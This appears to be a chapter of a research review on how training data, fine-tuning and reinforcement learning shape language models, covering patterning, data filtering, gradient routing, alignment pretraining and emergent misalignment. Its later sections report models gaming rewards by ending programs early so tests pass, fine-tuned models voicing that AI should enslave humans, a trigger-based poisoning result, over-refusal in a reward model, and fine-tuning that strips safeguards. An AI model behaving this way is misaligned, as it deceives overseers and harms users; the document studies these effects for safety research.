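Researchers can also keep the network and training procedure fixed and change only the training data. Developers already do this routinely, because choosing data is one of their main ways of shaping a model. If a behaviour doesn't appear after a certain kind of data is removed, that data was necessary for it to develop. Linking the data to a component inside the network requires further evidence.

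### Data that favour learning from the context

Language models learn from their prompts even though nobody trains them specifically to do so. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) investigated which properties of text lead to this ability. They used pictures of handwritten characters instead of text so that they could control the data's statistics. Each sequence showed eight pictures, each followed by its label, and then a ninth picture whose label the network had to predict. A character normally kept the same label throughout training, so the network could make every prediction by memorising which label went with each character.

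In some sequences, which Chan and colleagues call bursty, the ninth character had already appeared three times, so the network could also find its label in the context. In the other sequences, they drew the characters at random. They then tested the network on new characters with randomly assigned labels, where it could learn the labels only from the context, and on familiar characters that did not appear in the context, where it had to recall the labels from training.

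The more bursty sequences there were, the better the networks learned from context and the worse they memorised. The networks also needed many different characters, each of them rare. In-context learning improved with three changes that make memorising harder: increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, giving each character several possible labels, and varying each character's appearance more.

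No network did well on both tests when all characters were equally common, yet large language models can both remember facts and use their prompts. Chan and colleagues therefore made the frequency of the r-th most common character proportional to 1/r^a. If a is 0, all characters are equally common. If a is 1, roughly as for words in many languages, the ten most common of 1,600 characters account for 37 per cent of appearances. Near this value, the networks memorised the common characters but never the rare ones, and they still used the context for new characters.

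Recurrent networks of the same size did not learn from context when trained on the same data, so the data were sufficient only with a suitable architecture. The experiment also does not identify the mechanism, but the test requires finding a matching picture and copying its label, which is what an induction circuit does. Burstiness may therefore matter less for the tasks that HAPAX-trained models learned with very little copying.

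### Calculating which data to change

Chan and colleagues started from known properties of language and tested them one at a time. Patterning, the method of Wang and Murfet, instead calculates a change to the data from a desired change in the network. It uses susceptibilities, which measure how much a property of the network would shift if the training data shifted slightly. Let μ be a list of such properties, for example one number for each attention head, and let h be the weights on the different tokens in the training data. For small changes, and leaving out a constant factor:

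dμ = χ dh

The matrix χ has one row for each property and one column for each token. Gordon and colleagues showed that the response to any new mixture of data is the average of the responses to its tokens, so measuring single tokens is enough.

To use the equation for patterning, a researcher chooses the change dμ and solves for dh. There are far more tokens than properties, so many solutions exist. The Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, written χ†, picks the one with the smallest sum of squares:

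dh = χ† dμ

Suppose there is one property and two tokens, with susceptibilities of 3 and 1, and the goal is to raise the property by 1. Increasing the first token's weight by 1/3 would do it. The pseudoinverse instead increases the weights by 0.3 and 0.1, which has the same effect (3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1) with a smaller sum of squares, 0.10 instead of 0.11.

With many properties, it helps to split χ into patterns, as in the earlier analysis of the response matrix. Here u lists heads and v lists tokens, and the pseudoinverse reverses each link between them:

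χ† = (1/σ₁)v₁u₁ᵀ + (1/σ₂)v₂u₂ᵀ + …

If the target is the group of heads in u₂, the required change to the data is v₂/σ₂, so the change must be large when the link between heads and data is weak (σ₂ is small). If a target doesn't overlap with any of the patterns, no reweighting of these tokens will produce it, at least to first order.

The equation describes tiny changes to a Bayesian posterior around an existing checkpoint. In practice, researchers make large changes and retrain the network from scratch by gradient descent. The theory doesn't guarantee that this will work, so Wang and Murfet tested it.

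### Speeding up or blocking the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet first experimented on the three-million-parameter language model whose stages Hoogland and colleagues had mapped. In that model, the second pattern in χ links the induction circuit to tokens that complete a repeated sequence. Wang and Murfet scored each training token by its place in this pattern and changed the weight of the strongly linked tokens in the loss. As in HAPAX, the tokens stayed in the text. For each weight, they trained four models for up to about 20,000 steps.

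| Weight on the linked tokens | Induction heads | Variance explained by the second pattern (one model each) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none | 0.98% |
| 1 (ordinary training) | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Earlier and stronger | 2.88% |
| 4 | Earlier and stronger, often three | 2.16% |

The models therefore needed to learn from these tokens to form the circuit in the usual time. The experiment is less convincing as a test of the formula, because most people who know what an induction head does would have chosen similar tokens. A comparison with a simple rule, such as reweighting every repeated pair of tokens, would show what the susceptibilities add. Calculating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to be lower for larger models, and suggest training a second model to predict the values.

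Besides affecting induction, a weight of 0 somewhat changed the model's responses to parts of words, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. In the runs compared, every altered weighting led to a higher loss on ordinary text than normal training did.

Wang and Murfet also tried to create a new structure. They replaced half of the closing curly brackets in the training text with runs of up to 50 brackets. The drawing of the new model's susceptibilities had a fin for brackets, like the original model's "spacing fin". The result supports the idea that repeated patterns in data produce matching structure, but it does not test the calculation, because they chose the change by looking at the drawings.

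### Choosing between two rules that fit the same data

The second experiment is a harder test, because the right change to the data was not obvious in advance. It builds on work by Victoria Li and colleagues, who trained small transformers to decide whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. They left out every string that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as "))((". Two rules then fit the training data perfectly:

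- **Nested** accepts only correctly nested strings.
- **Equal-Count** accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets.

The excluded strings show which rule a network learned. A network that learned the Nested rule rejects them and scores near 1, while one that learned the Equal-Count rule accepts them and scores near 0.

Both rules have the same training loss, so in the free energy formula they differ only in complexity. To leading order, the odds between two such solutions depend on n^Δλ, where n is the number of examples and Δλ is the difference in their local learning coefficients (LLCs). With the 200,000 training examples used here, raising one solution's LLC by 0.5 would make it about 450 times less probable relative to the other. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for examples that would raise the LLC of one rule more than the other.

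Here χ has just two rows, χ^N for Nested and χ^EQ for Equal-Count. The target that favours Nested is a fall in the first LLC and an equal rise in the second. The pseudoinverse then gives:

dh ∝ (a + b)χ^EQ − (b + c)χ^N

where a and c are the squared lengths of χ^N and χ^EQ, and b is their inner product. If the two rows are equally long, this reduces to the difference χ^EQ − χ^N. Examples that complicate Equal-Count more than Nested should get more weight, and the reverse change should favour Equal-Count.

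Wang and Murfet measured 1,024 examples, looked at those with the largest differences, and wrote programs to generate more of the same kind, rather than applying these weights directly. "Almost nested" strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Based on the measurements, Wang and Murfet predicted that these would make Nested more complex. "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than the other and tend to have closing brackets before their partners. They predicted that these would make Equal-Count more complex. Both kinds of string are wrong under both rules, so adding them gave the networks no direct evidence for either rule. Wang and Murfet replaced some of the original wrong strings with these and trained 100 new networks on each dataset.

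| Training data | Average score on the excluded strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

When the training data included more "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. The other change to the data moved the networks towards Nested, but less strongly. A developer could therefore change how a network handles unfamiliar inputs by adding examples that the unwanted rule already gets right.

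The explanation is less certain than the result. As predicted, the "almost nested" strings raised the LLC of Nested networks and hardly affected Equal-Count networks. But the "almost equal" strings, which were meant to raise the LLC of Equal-Count networks, lowered it for both rules. This may be because the change was too large for a linear approximation. The LLC fell most for Nested networks, so the balance between the rules still shifted in the intended direction. Learning speed might also explain part of the first result. An "almost nested" string breaks the nesting rule only at its very end, so a half-learned nesting check would often miss the mistake, while a count would catch it.

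### Debiasing a reward model

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers so that reinforcement learning can make the better ones more likely. It learns from pairs of answers in which people or other models have chosen one and rejected the other. For scores r⁺ (chosen) and r⁻ (rejected), the loss is −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ turns the difference into a probability. Chosen answers are often longer, and reward models tend to exaggerate this pattern, giving higher scores to length and elaborate formatting in general.

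Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, tried to remove this bias from a reward model with nine billion parameters, built on Google's Gemma 2. They used RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents the same answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. In its Easy comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in the Normal ones the styles match, and in the Hard ones the wrong answer is more elaborate. The researchers asked for a higher loss on Easy comparisons and a lower loss on Hard ones, and gave each training pair the weight:

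weight = 1 + α · (its entry in χ† dμ)

The number α sets the strength of the change. About 5 per cent of the 74,508 pairs received negative weights, and the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs. They also tried a more detailed target with separate goals for five kinds of request. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

| | Ordinary training | Simple target | Detailed target |
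|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| All RM-Bench | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

With the simple target, the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 to 17 percentage points. The model therefore relied less on style, but its overall accuracy hardly changed. The independent evidence is limited because RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main test, and the researchers also consulted RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, when they chose their settings.

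As a side effect, the simple target cut Easy accuracy from 96 to 52 per cent on harmless requests that a model should answer rather than refuse. Because every weight belongs to a particular pair, Wang and colleagues could look for the cause among the pairs. They found 2,112 in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. Discouraging length had also discouraged the model from preferring full answers to refusals. When the researchers reset these weights to 1 and retrained the model, the drop shrank from 44 to 13 points and the gain on Hard comparisons remained.

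The same weights worked almost as well or better in Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, where Hard accuracy rose by 16.0 and 13.6 points, but in a Llama model it rose by only 2.8 points. The method can transfer within a family of models, which helps to justify the roughly 2,000 GPU-hours spent computing the susceptibilities.

The weights were far too large for the linear approximation to hold, so the researchers used the theory to choose a direction and found a useful strength by trial. They also targeted benchmark losses rather than attention heads or other components. The experiment supports patterning as a way to choose data, but it doesn't show which mechanism inside the reward model changed.

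### When an example matters

Patterning as tested so far applies one set of weights for the whole of training. But the effect of an example may depend on when the network sees it. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, studied this with a Bayesian measure of how much one example affects the loss on another:

influence of i on j = −Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_j)

Here ℓ_i and ℓ_j are the losses on the two examples, and the covariance is over parameter settings near a checkpoint. A negative influence means that giving i more weight lowers the loss on j, so i helps the network learn j.

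Singular learning theory predicts that influence can change abruptly at a Bayesian phase transition. If the posterior is split between an old solution with probability p and a new one with probability 1 − p, then:

Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_j) = average covariance within the solutions + p(1 − p) · Δ_i · Δ_j

Δ_i is the difference between the two solutions' average losses on example i. Suppose the new solution lowers the loss on both examples by 2. The last term is 0.19 when the old solution still has 95 per cent of the probability, and reaches 1 when the two solutions are equally likely. If the new solution instead lowers one loss by 2 and raises the other by 2, the term is −1 when the solutions are equally likely, because the two examples favour different solutions.

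Lee and colleagues tested this in a deep linear network that learned the features of animals and plants. It first learned to tell animals from plants, and during that stage the example "dog" helped it learn "sparrow". Later it learned to tell mammals from birds, and "dog" became harmful to "sparrow". The researchers also removed examples for short periods, which changed the loss most during the stage when the estimated influence peaked. An attribution method that adds up an example's effects over the whole run could miss the change from help to harm, since the two may cancel out.

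To test timing in a language model, researchers trained copies of a three-million-parameter transformer from the same starting weights, on the same data in the same order. In each copy, tokens that completed a repeated pattern counted four times as much as usual for one 500-step period. Periods within roughly the first 1,500 steps delayed the induction heads or prevented them from forming stably. A period starting at step 2,000 made little difference to when the heads formed. Periods starting at steps 4,000 and 5,000 produced a rapid rise in the induction score, well before its normal peak around step 9,000.

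This experiment directly tests when data matter, but the early failures are hard to interpret. Wang and Murfet also gave similar tokens four times their normal weight from the first step onwards, and the corresponding circuits formed early, so early emphasis is not necessarily harmful if it continues. Part of the damage may have come from suddenly changing the token weights and then changing them back. Applying the same change to randomly chosen tokens would test this. Repeating the runs from other initial network parameters would show how much the results vary by chance.

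Bruijns and colleagues reported in 2026 that the order in which a network learns whole tasks changes how separable its circuits are. If this holds generally, two networks could learn the same tasks from the same examples and still differ in whether ablation can remove one ability without damaging another. Knowing how much of each kind of data was used in training would then not be enough to predict how a network is organised.

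### Filtering knowledge out of pretraining

The largest data experiments remove a whole subject from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained three 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They left one model's data unfiltered. For the other two, they removed text related to dangerous biology, using a fairly harmless set of facts as a stand-in for knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon.

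Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, which came to about 8 per cent of the main pretraining data and 9 per cent of the data for the final part of pretraining. The weak filter was the same until the final part, where a classifier checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones, reducing the share removed to 5 per cent.

The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. They also lost accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions, though these are a poorer test because always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original benchmark, against 25 per cent for guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They found no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

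O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. Filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, whereas safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred. One of these safeguards, Circuit Breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its processing of harmful text. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid it, but the same fine-tuning did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. This suggests that Circuit Breaking hides knowledge that is still in the model, while filtering largely prevents the model from acquiring it.

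If filtering the training data prevents a capability from forming, the removed data were necessary for it, given the architecture, the remaining data and the amount of training. This result does not identify which component failed to form. The model might never have stored the facts, or it might have stored some of them without learning to retrieve them. The resistance to fine-tuning makes the first explanation more likely, but O'Brien and colleagues leave open how the filtered and unfiltered models differ internally. Comparing the two models' components could help answer that question.

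The filtered models performed well when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. They had evidently learned to read and use biological text, and mainly lacked the stored facts. This limits filtering as a safeguard, because a model with a search tool could look the facts up. Combining the abstracts with fine-tuning defeated every defence the researchers tried.

Filtering also changes what a model learns from the rest of its data. O'Brien and colleagues trained all three models on the same number of tokens, so the filtered ones saw some of the remaining text more than once. They acknowledge that removing so much data may have effects that standard benchmarks miss. Adding data can also backfire. When they mixed in documents with deliberately false biology, the filtered models' scores on the dangerous-knowledge tests often went up, possibly because the documents made the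 models familiar enough with the subject to exploit hints in the questions.

Filtering documents works best when a capability depends on a small, recognisable part of the data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge does, but that general tendencies, such as producing toxic text, do not. Induction does not, because repeated sequences occur in almost every long document. HAPAX and the patterning experiment therefore both had to select individual tokens rather than whole documents.

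In 2026, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford used token-level filtering to reduce models' medical knowledge. Filtering tokens can exclude a few medical sentences from a document about something else and keep the rest. For the same loss of medical ability, it did less damage to other abilities than filtering whole documents. Token filtering had a larger effect on larger models. By their estimate, the largest filtered models performed on medical text as if they had been trained with 7,000 times less computation. Later training could still shape how the filtered models responded to medical questions.

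### Gradient routing

A filter controls whether a model learns from a piece of text. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, controls which of the model's parameters learn from it. In simplified form, the update for an example x becomes:

θ ← θ − η · m(x) ⊙ ∇L(x)

The mask m(x) has one entry for each parameter, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. An entry of 1 lets the example change that parameter, and an entry of 0 prevents it. For example, a developer could let text about viruses update only a reserved group of neurons and delete the group after training. The text still passes through the whole network, but it does not directly update the other parameters.

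Cloud and colleagues trained a small image network to keep its information about the digits 0 to 4 in one half of its internal code and about 5 to 9 in the other. They also trained language models so that deleting a reserved part removed a chosen kind of knowledge. The method worked even when they had labelled only some of the relevant data. A likely reason is that once the reserved part can predict a kind of text, the remaining error is small, so similar unlabelled text changes the other parts little. If developers instead filter the data, any document the filter misses can change the whole network.

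If deleting the reserved part removes the capability, the finished network needs that part for the capability. This doesn't show where the capability would have formed in ordinary training, because the developer chose the place. But since researchers know roughly where the capability formed in this network, they could use it to check whether refined LLCs or susceptibilities identify the right location.

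Deletion may also harm abilities that the developer wanted to keep, because the rest of the network was trained alongside the reserved part and may depend on its output. Most subjects also overlap with others. A model that learns about viruses only in its reserved part can still learn general cell biology in the rest of the network, and may be able to infer some of the deleted facts from that.

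## Comparing the effects of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

O'Brien and colleagues filtered pretraining data to limit what a model knows. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also affect how a model behaves, including whether it refuses a dangerous request, flatters its user or cheats on a test. Researchers disagree about how much each stage contributes.

On one view, a model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of writer, such as a doctor, a swindler or a patient teacher, and later phases select which of these characters the chatbot plays. On the other view, later phases create dispositions that the pretrained model lacked. Reinforcement learning is the most likely to do this, since it rewards whatever works, including behaviour that no one has written down. If the first view is right, models with different pretraining should stay different after the same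 fine-tuning, and a bad habit that appears late in training should use internal structure that was already there.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Two finished chatbots usually differ in both their pretraining and their fine-tuning, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two phases. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used a design they call cross-tuning. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of the two instruction datasets that developers had used for these models, Tulu-2 and Flan. They trained each of the four combinations with three random seeds.

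The researchers tested the models for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement known from human psychology. Each test compares a neutral prompt with one that contains a nudge. In the anchoring test, the neutral prompt asks how much to allocate to some purpose, and the other first asks whether the amount will be more than 74 per cent. Scores run from −1 to 1 and are positive when the nudge moves the answers in the direction the bias predicts. Each model has a list of 32 scores, and the researchers compared how far apart these lists were.

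| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| Instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| Random choice | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

The silhouette score compares each model's distance from its own group with its distance from the other. It is 1 for perfectly separate groups and about 0 for arbitrary ones. Only the grouping by pretrained model scored significantly better than chance, and an algorithm that chose its own two groups scored no higher. When the researchers compared scores for thousands of individual scenarios instead of 32 averages, the instruction data also had a significant but smaller effect (0.034, against 0.066 for the pretrained model).

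The pretrained model therefore mattered more than the instruction data, though neither effect was large. Models with different pretraining were only 12 per cent farther apart than models with the same pretraining. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so "pretraining" here includes every difference between them before fine-tuning. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had fine-tuned. Those two models are much more alike in design, so architecture is a less likely explanation.

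The biases often did not appear until after fine-tuning. On one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is, OLMo scored 0.04 as a pretrained model and −0.32 after its original fine-tuning, while T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. Most models fine-tuned on the other model's instructions kept the direction of bias associated with their own pretrained model. Itzhak and colleagues infer that pretraining leaves a latent bias, which fine-tuning brings out. But fine-tuning a model specifically to ignore anchors might well override its pretraining. The experiment does not test this, because neither set of instructions was about these biases.

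### Adding text about AI to pretraining

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Alignment Pretraining* by changing only the pretraining text. They used language models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. They suspected that models learn how an AI is supposed to behave partly from what people write about AI, much of which describes machines that deceive or rebel.

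They trained a baseline model on ordinary web text and a second model on web text with most discussion of AI removed. For two others, they kept the ordinary web text and added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. In one set the AI chooses what its developers would want (the aligned option), and in the other it chooses the misaligned option.

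They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and tested whether the effect carried over to situations the documents had not covered.

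| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to give helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model whose pretraining text included aligned examples chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the baseline. The effect of the pretraining text therefore persisted through both later phases.

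However, the model pretrained on misaligned examples ended up less misaligned than the baseline after later training, the opposite of the expected effect. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. If so, pretraining shaped what the later phases could do, but the model did not simply inherit the behaviour in its pretraining data.

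The timing results also count against the idea that early training fixes later conduct. Adding the aligned documents only in the last 1 per cent of training before fine-tuning worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After the later phases, the model given them late made misaligned choices 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for the model given them throughout. Before those phases, adding them late had the larger effect. These results show no sign of a critical period like the one in image classifiers trained on blurred pictures. The important thing seems to be that the model learned from documents about AI at some point, which a developer can arrange for an existing model with little extra training.

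Choosing between two written options is a weak test of conduct, because a model may have learned which answer a good AI is supposed to give without being disposed to act on it during a long task. Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition and did not test reinforcement learning. Adding the aligned text also lowered scores on general benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points. But other work supports their findings. In 2025 Pratyush Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful web pages as safer text for pretraining and added examples of refusals. The share of harmful requests that succeeded on standard safety tests fell from about 39 to 8 per cent.

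### Whether reinforcement learning creates or amplifies

For reinforcement learning, the repertoire view has an exact form. Developers often reward a model's outputs while penalising it for moving away from the model it started as. The best possible result under this objective is:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(reward of y / β)

Here y is an output and β is the strength of the penalty. Training of this kind only multiplies probabilities that already exist. But a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so the formula rules out almost no behaviour. Suppose a behaviour starts with a probability of one in a million and receives 14β more reward than the alternatives. Training multiplies its odds by e^14, or about 1.2 million, which makes it more likely than not. The practical obstacle is that the model has to produce the behaviour by chance before any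 reward can reinforce it. Whether one calls the result amplification or creation depends partly on how rare the behaviour was before training.

One way to look for rare abilities is to let the model try many times. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and code with the original models. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with many attempts the original models solved as many problems or more. Repeated attempts can reveal solutions that a model rarely produces. A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning had apparently made the models more reliable at solutions they could already find, and had made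 some other solutions rarer.

That year, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on a mathematics test rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics. The gain seems to have come from strengthening Qwen's existing habit of reasoning by writing out computer code, which it did in 65 per cent of its answers before the training and more than 90 per cent afterwards. Llama and OLMo models, which had different pretraining, gained little or nothing from random rewards.

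Other experiments found that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities. Lifan Yuan and colleagues first taught a model a set of artificial functions that rearrange strings of letters, then rewarded it for applying two in a row. The model learned to combine functions it had never seen together, and could then chain more than two. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same problems did not teach it to do this. Charlie Zhang and colleagues, who also controlled the pretraining data, found that reinforcement learning extended what a model could do even when they allowed it 128 attempts at each problem. This happened only when the problems were just beyond the model's ability and pretraining had covered the basic skills.

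These results conflict less than they seem to, because practising problems that a model can sometimes solve makes it more reliable, while practising combinations of known skills can produce new abilities. All date from 2025 and involve small models or fairly short training runs, so they are weak evidence about current models that have had far more reinforcement learning. They also concern skill at tasks with right answers, and a disposition to deceive could arise differently.

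### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

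In a control experiment, the users in the training data said they needed insecure code for a security class, and training on similar code did not produce broad misalignment. The flawed code alone therefore cannot be the cause. The model apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly insert flaws into a user's program.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. It also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so it does not depend on undoing that training. With 6,000 examples in total, misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice was wrong, but with code, 75 per cent of the examples had to be bad. The effects of training data also do not simply add up. Clarke, Dubiński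 and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a model on 5,000 poisoned examples and saw no effect. After they mixed in 100,000 clean examples, the model gave German answers to 72 per cent of prompts containing a trigger name.

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by reinforcement learning, rewarding o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers. The model became broadly misaligned even though a reward is a single number and contains much less information than a written answer. In its written reasoning, it sometimes mentioned taking on another character, such as a "bad boy persona". Wang and colleagues conclude that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

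In these reinforcement learning runs, the models without safety training became much more misaligned than those with it. This difference did not appear after fine-tuning on written answers. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, so the model's starting tendencies affect which behaviours can be rewarded.

### Testing a persona feature

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's activity while it read pretraining text. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice, and tested each by steering, which adds a multiple of the feature's direction d to the model's internal state h:

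h ← h + αd

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α suppresses it. Ten features strongly affected misalignment. The one with the strongest effect activates on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text, so the researchers named it "toxic persona". Its activity rose more in every misaligned model in the comparison than in any aligned one.

Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers without any fine-tuning, which is evidence that the feature is sufficient to cause misalignment in the finished network. Suppressing it in the misaligned models made their misaligned answers much rarer. This is evidence that the feature is also necessary, but steering with a negative α can push the model past the point where the feature is simply absent. The other nine features could also induce or suppress misalignment, so the toxic persona feature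 is not the only one that can cause it.

No single feature reproduced the mixture of faults found in any of the models trained on bad advice, and the mixture varied with the advice. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, whereas strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors.

Anna Soligo and colleagues ran a stricter ablation in 2025 on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They took the average difference in internal activity between misaligned and aligned answers, scaled it to length one and removed only the part of the model's state that lay along it:

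h ← h − (h · d)d

Removing a direction taken from one fine-tuned model greatly reduced misalignment, including in models fine-tuned on different data. Adding the direction to the original model produced misaligned answers. If each fine-tuning run had built its own mechanism, there would be no obvious reason for a direction from one run to work in the others. The shared direction is therefore some of the best evidence that fine-tuning uses structure that already exists.

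The evidence from the sparse autoencoder is weaker on this point. Wang and colleagues trained their dictionary on pretraining text, so it could only contain features active in that text and would have missed any direction that fine-tuning created from scratch. They expect that longer fine-tuning might call for other tools, such as crosscoders.

The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Further fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code reduced it to 0.1 per cent of answers, and the same amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. This fits the repertoire view, since a model could hardly relearn its whole character from so few examples. But the model corrected with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. The tendency to write insecure code therefore outlasted the broader misalignment, and the two may have separate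 causes.

### Whether the change is abrupt

Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues reduced the fine-tuning to something small enough to watch. They froze the model and trained only a low-rank adapter, which adds a simple matrix to an existing weight matrix W:

W′ = W + baᵀ

The vector a determines which inputs the adapter responds to, and b is the direction it adds to the model's internal state. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice could produce emergent misalignment through this one pair of vectors. During training, b changed direction sharply within a short interval. When the researchers amplified the adapter at each checkpoint, misalignment rose steeply over about the same interval.

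They describe this as a phase transition. The result calls for caution because they had to amplify the adapter, so it shows what the new direction can do at a higher strength than the model actually uses. Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch compared the models' answers statistically and found that the behaviour changed after the gradient peak that others had used to date the transition.

The toxic persona feature's activity rose substantially when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, even though the misalignment score was zero. This would fit a delay between internal and visible change, but the comparison is between finished models trained on different data, not checkpoints from one run. It shows that the feature is a more sensitive indicator than the score, but not which changes first during training.

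### Persona vectors and preventative steering

A sparse autoencoder with millions of features is expensive to train. Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, described a cheaper method in 2025 that starts from a description of a trait, such as flattery:

1. A language model writes pairs of instructions, one asking for the trait and one discouraging it, along with questions that might bring it out.
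2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. The researchers average its internal activity over answers that show the trait, and subtract the average over answers that do not.

Chen and colleagues calculated persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity associated with particular traits, for malice ("evil"), flattery and making up facts in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on various datasets, the shift in a model's activity along each vector correlated with how strongly it showed the trait, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97. The vectors can also help predict the outcome from the data before fine-tuning.

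Developers can suppress an unwanted trait by subtracting its vector while the model is in use, but this tends to make the model worse at other things. Chen and colleagues propose an alternative, preventative steering, in which they add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards.

A toy example shows why this can help. Suppose the training data pull the model's activity along the "evil" direction towards 1. Let w be the part that comes from the model's own parameters and s the part that the researcher adds, with the loss:

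L = (w + s − 1)²

Without steering, s is 0 and training moves w from 0 to 1. If the researcher sets s to 1, the loss is already zero, so the gradient is zero and w stays at 0. When the researcher removes s after training, the model has no more of the trait than it had before. Singh and colleagues' clamping experiments also relied on the fact that gradient descent does not learn what the researcher has already supplied. In the real models, preventative steering limited the growth of the trait and preserved general ability better than steering after training did.

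In 2025 Helena Casademunt and colleagues tried the opposite intervention, removing selected directions from the model's internal state throughout fine-tuning so that the model could not use them to fit the data. When they trained on the same insecure code, this reduced misaligned answers about tenfold, and the model still learned the coding task. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether the directions are necessary for the misalignment to develop. They seem to be mostly necessary, at least over a short fine-tuning run. In a longer run, the model might develop a substitute, as language models did when Şahin and colleagues tried to suppress induction heads by penalising their attention pattern.

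### Misalignment learned from exploiting rewards

Reward hacking is a more ordinary danger than fine-tuning on deliberately bad answers. A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score without doing the task, for example by ending a program early so that the automatic tests record a success. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking in coding environments that had been used to train the company's real models.

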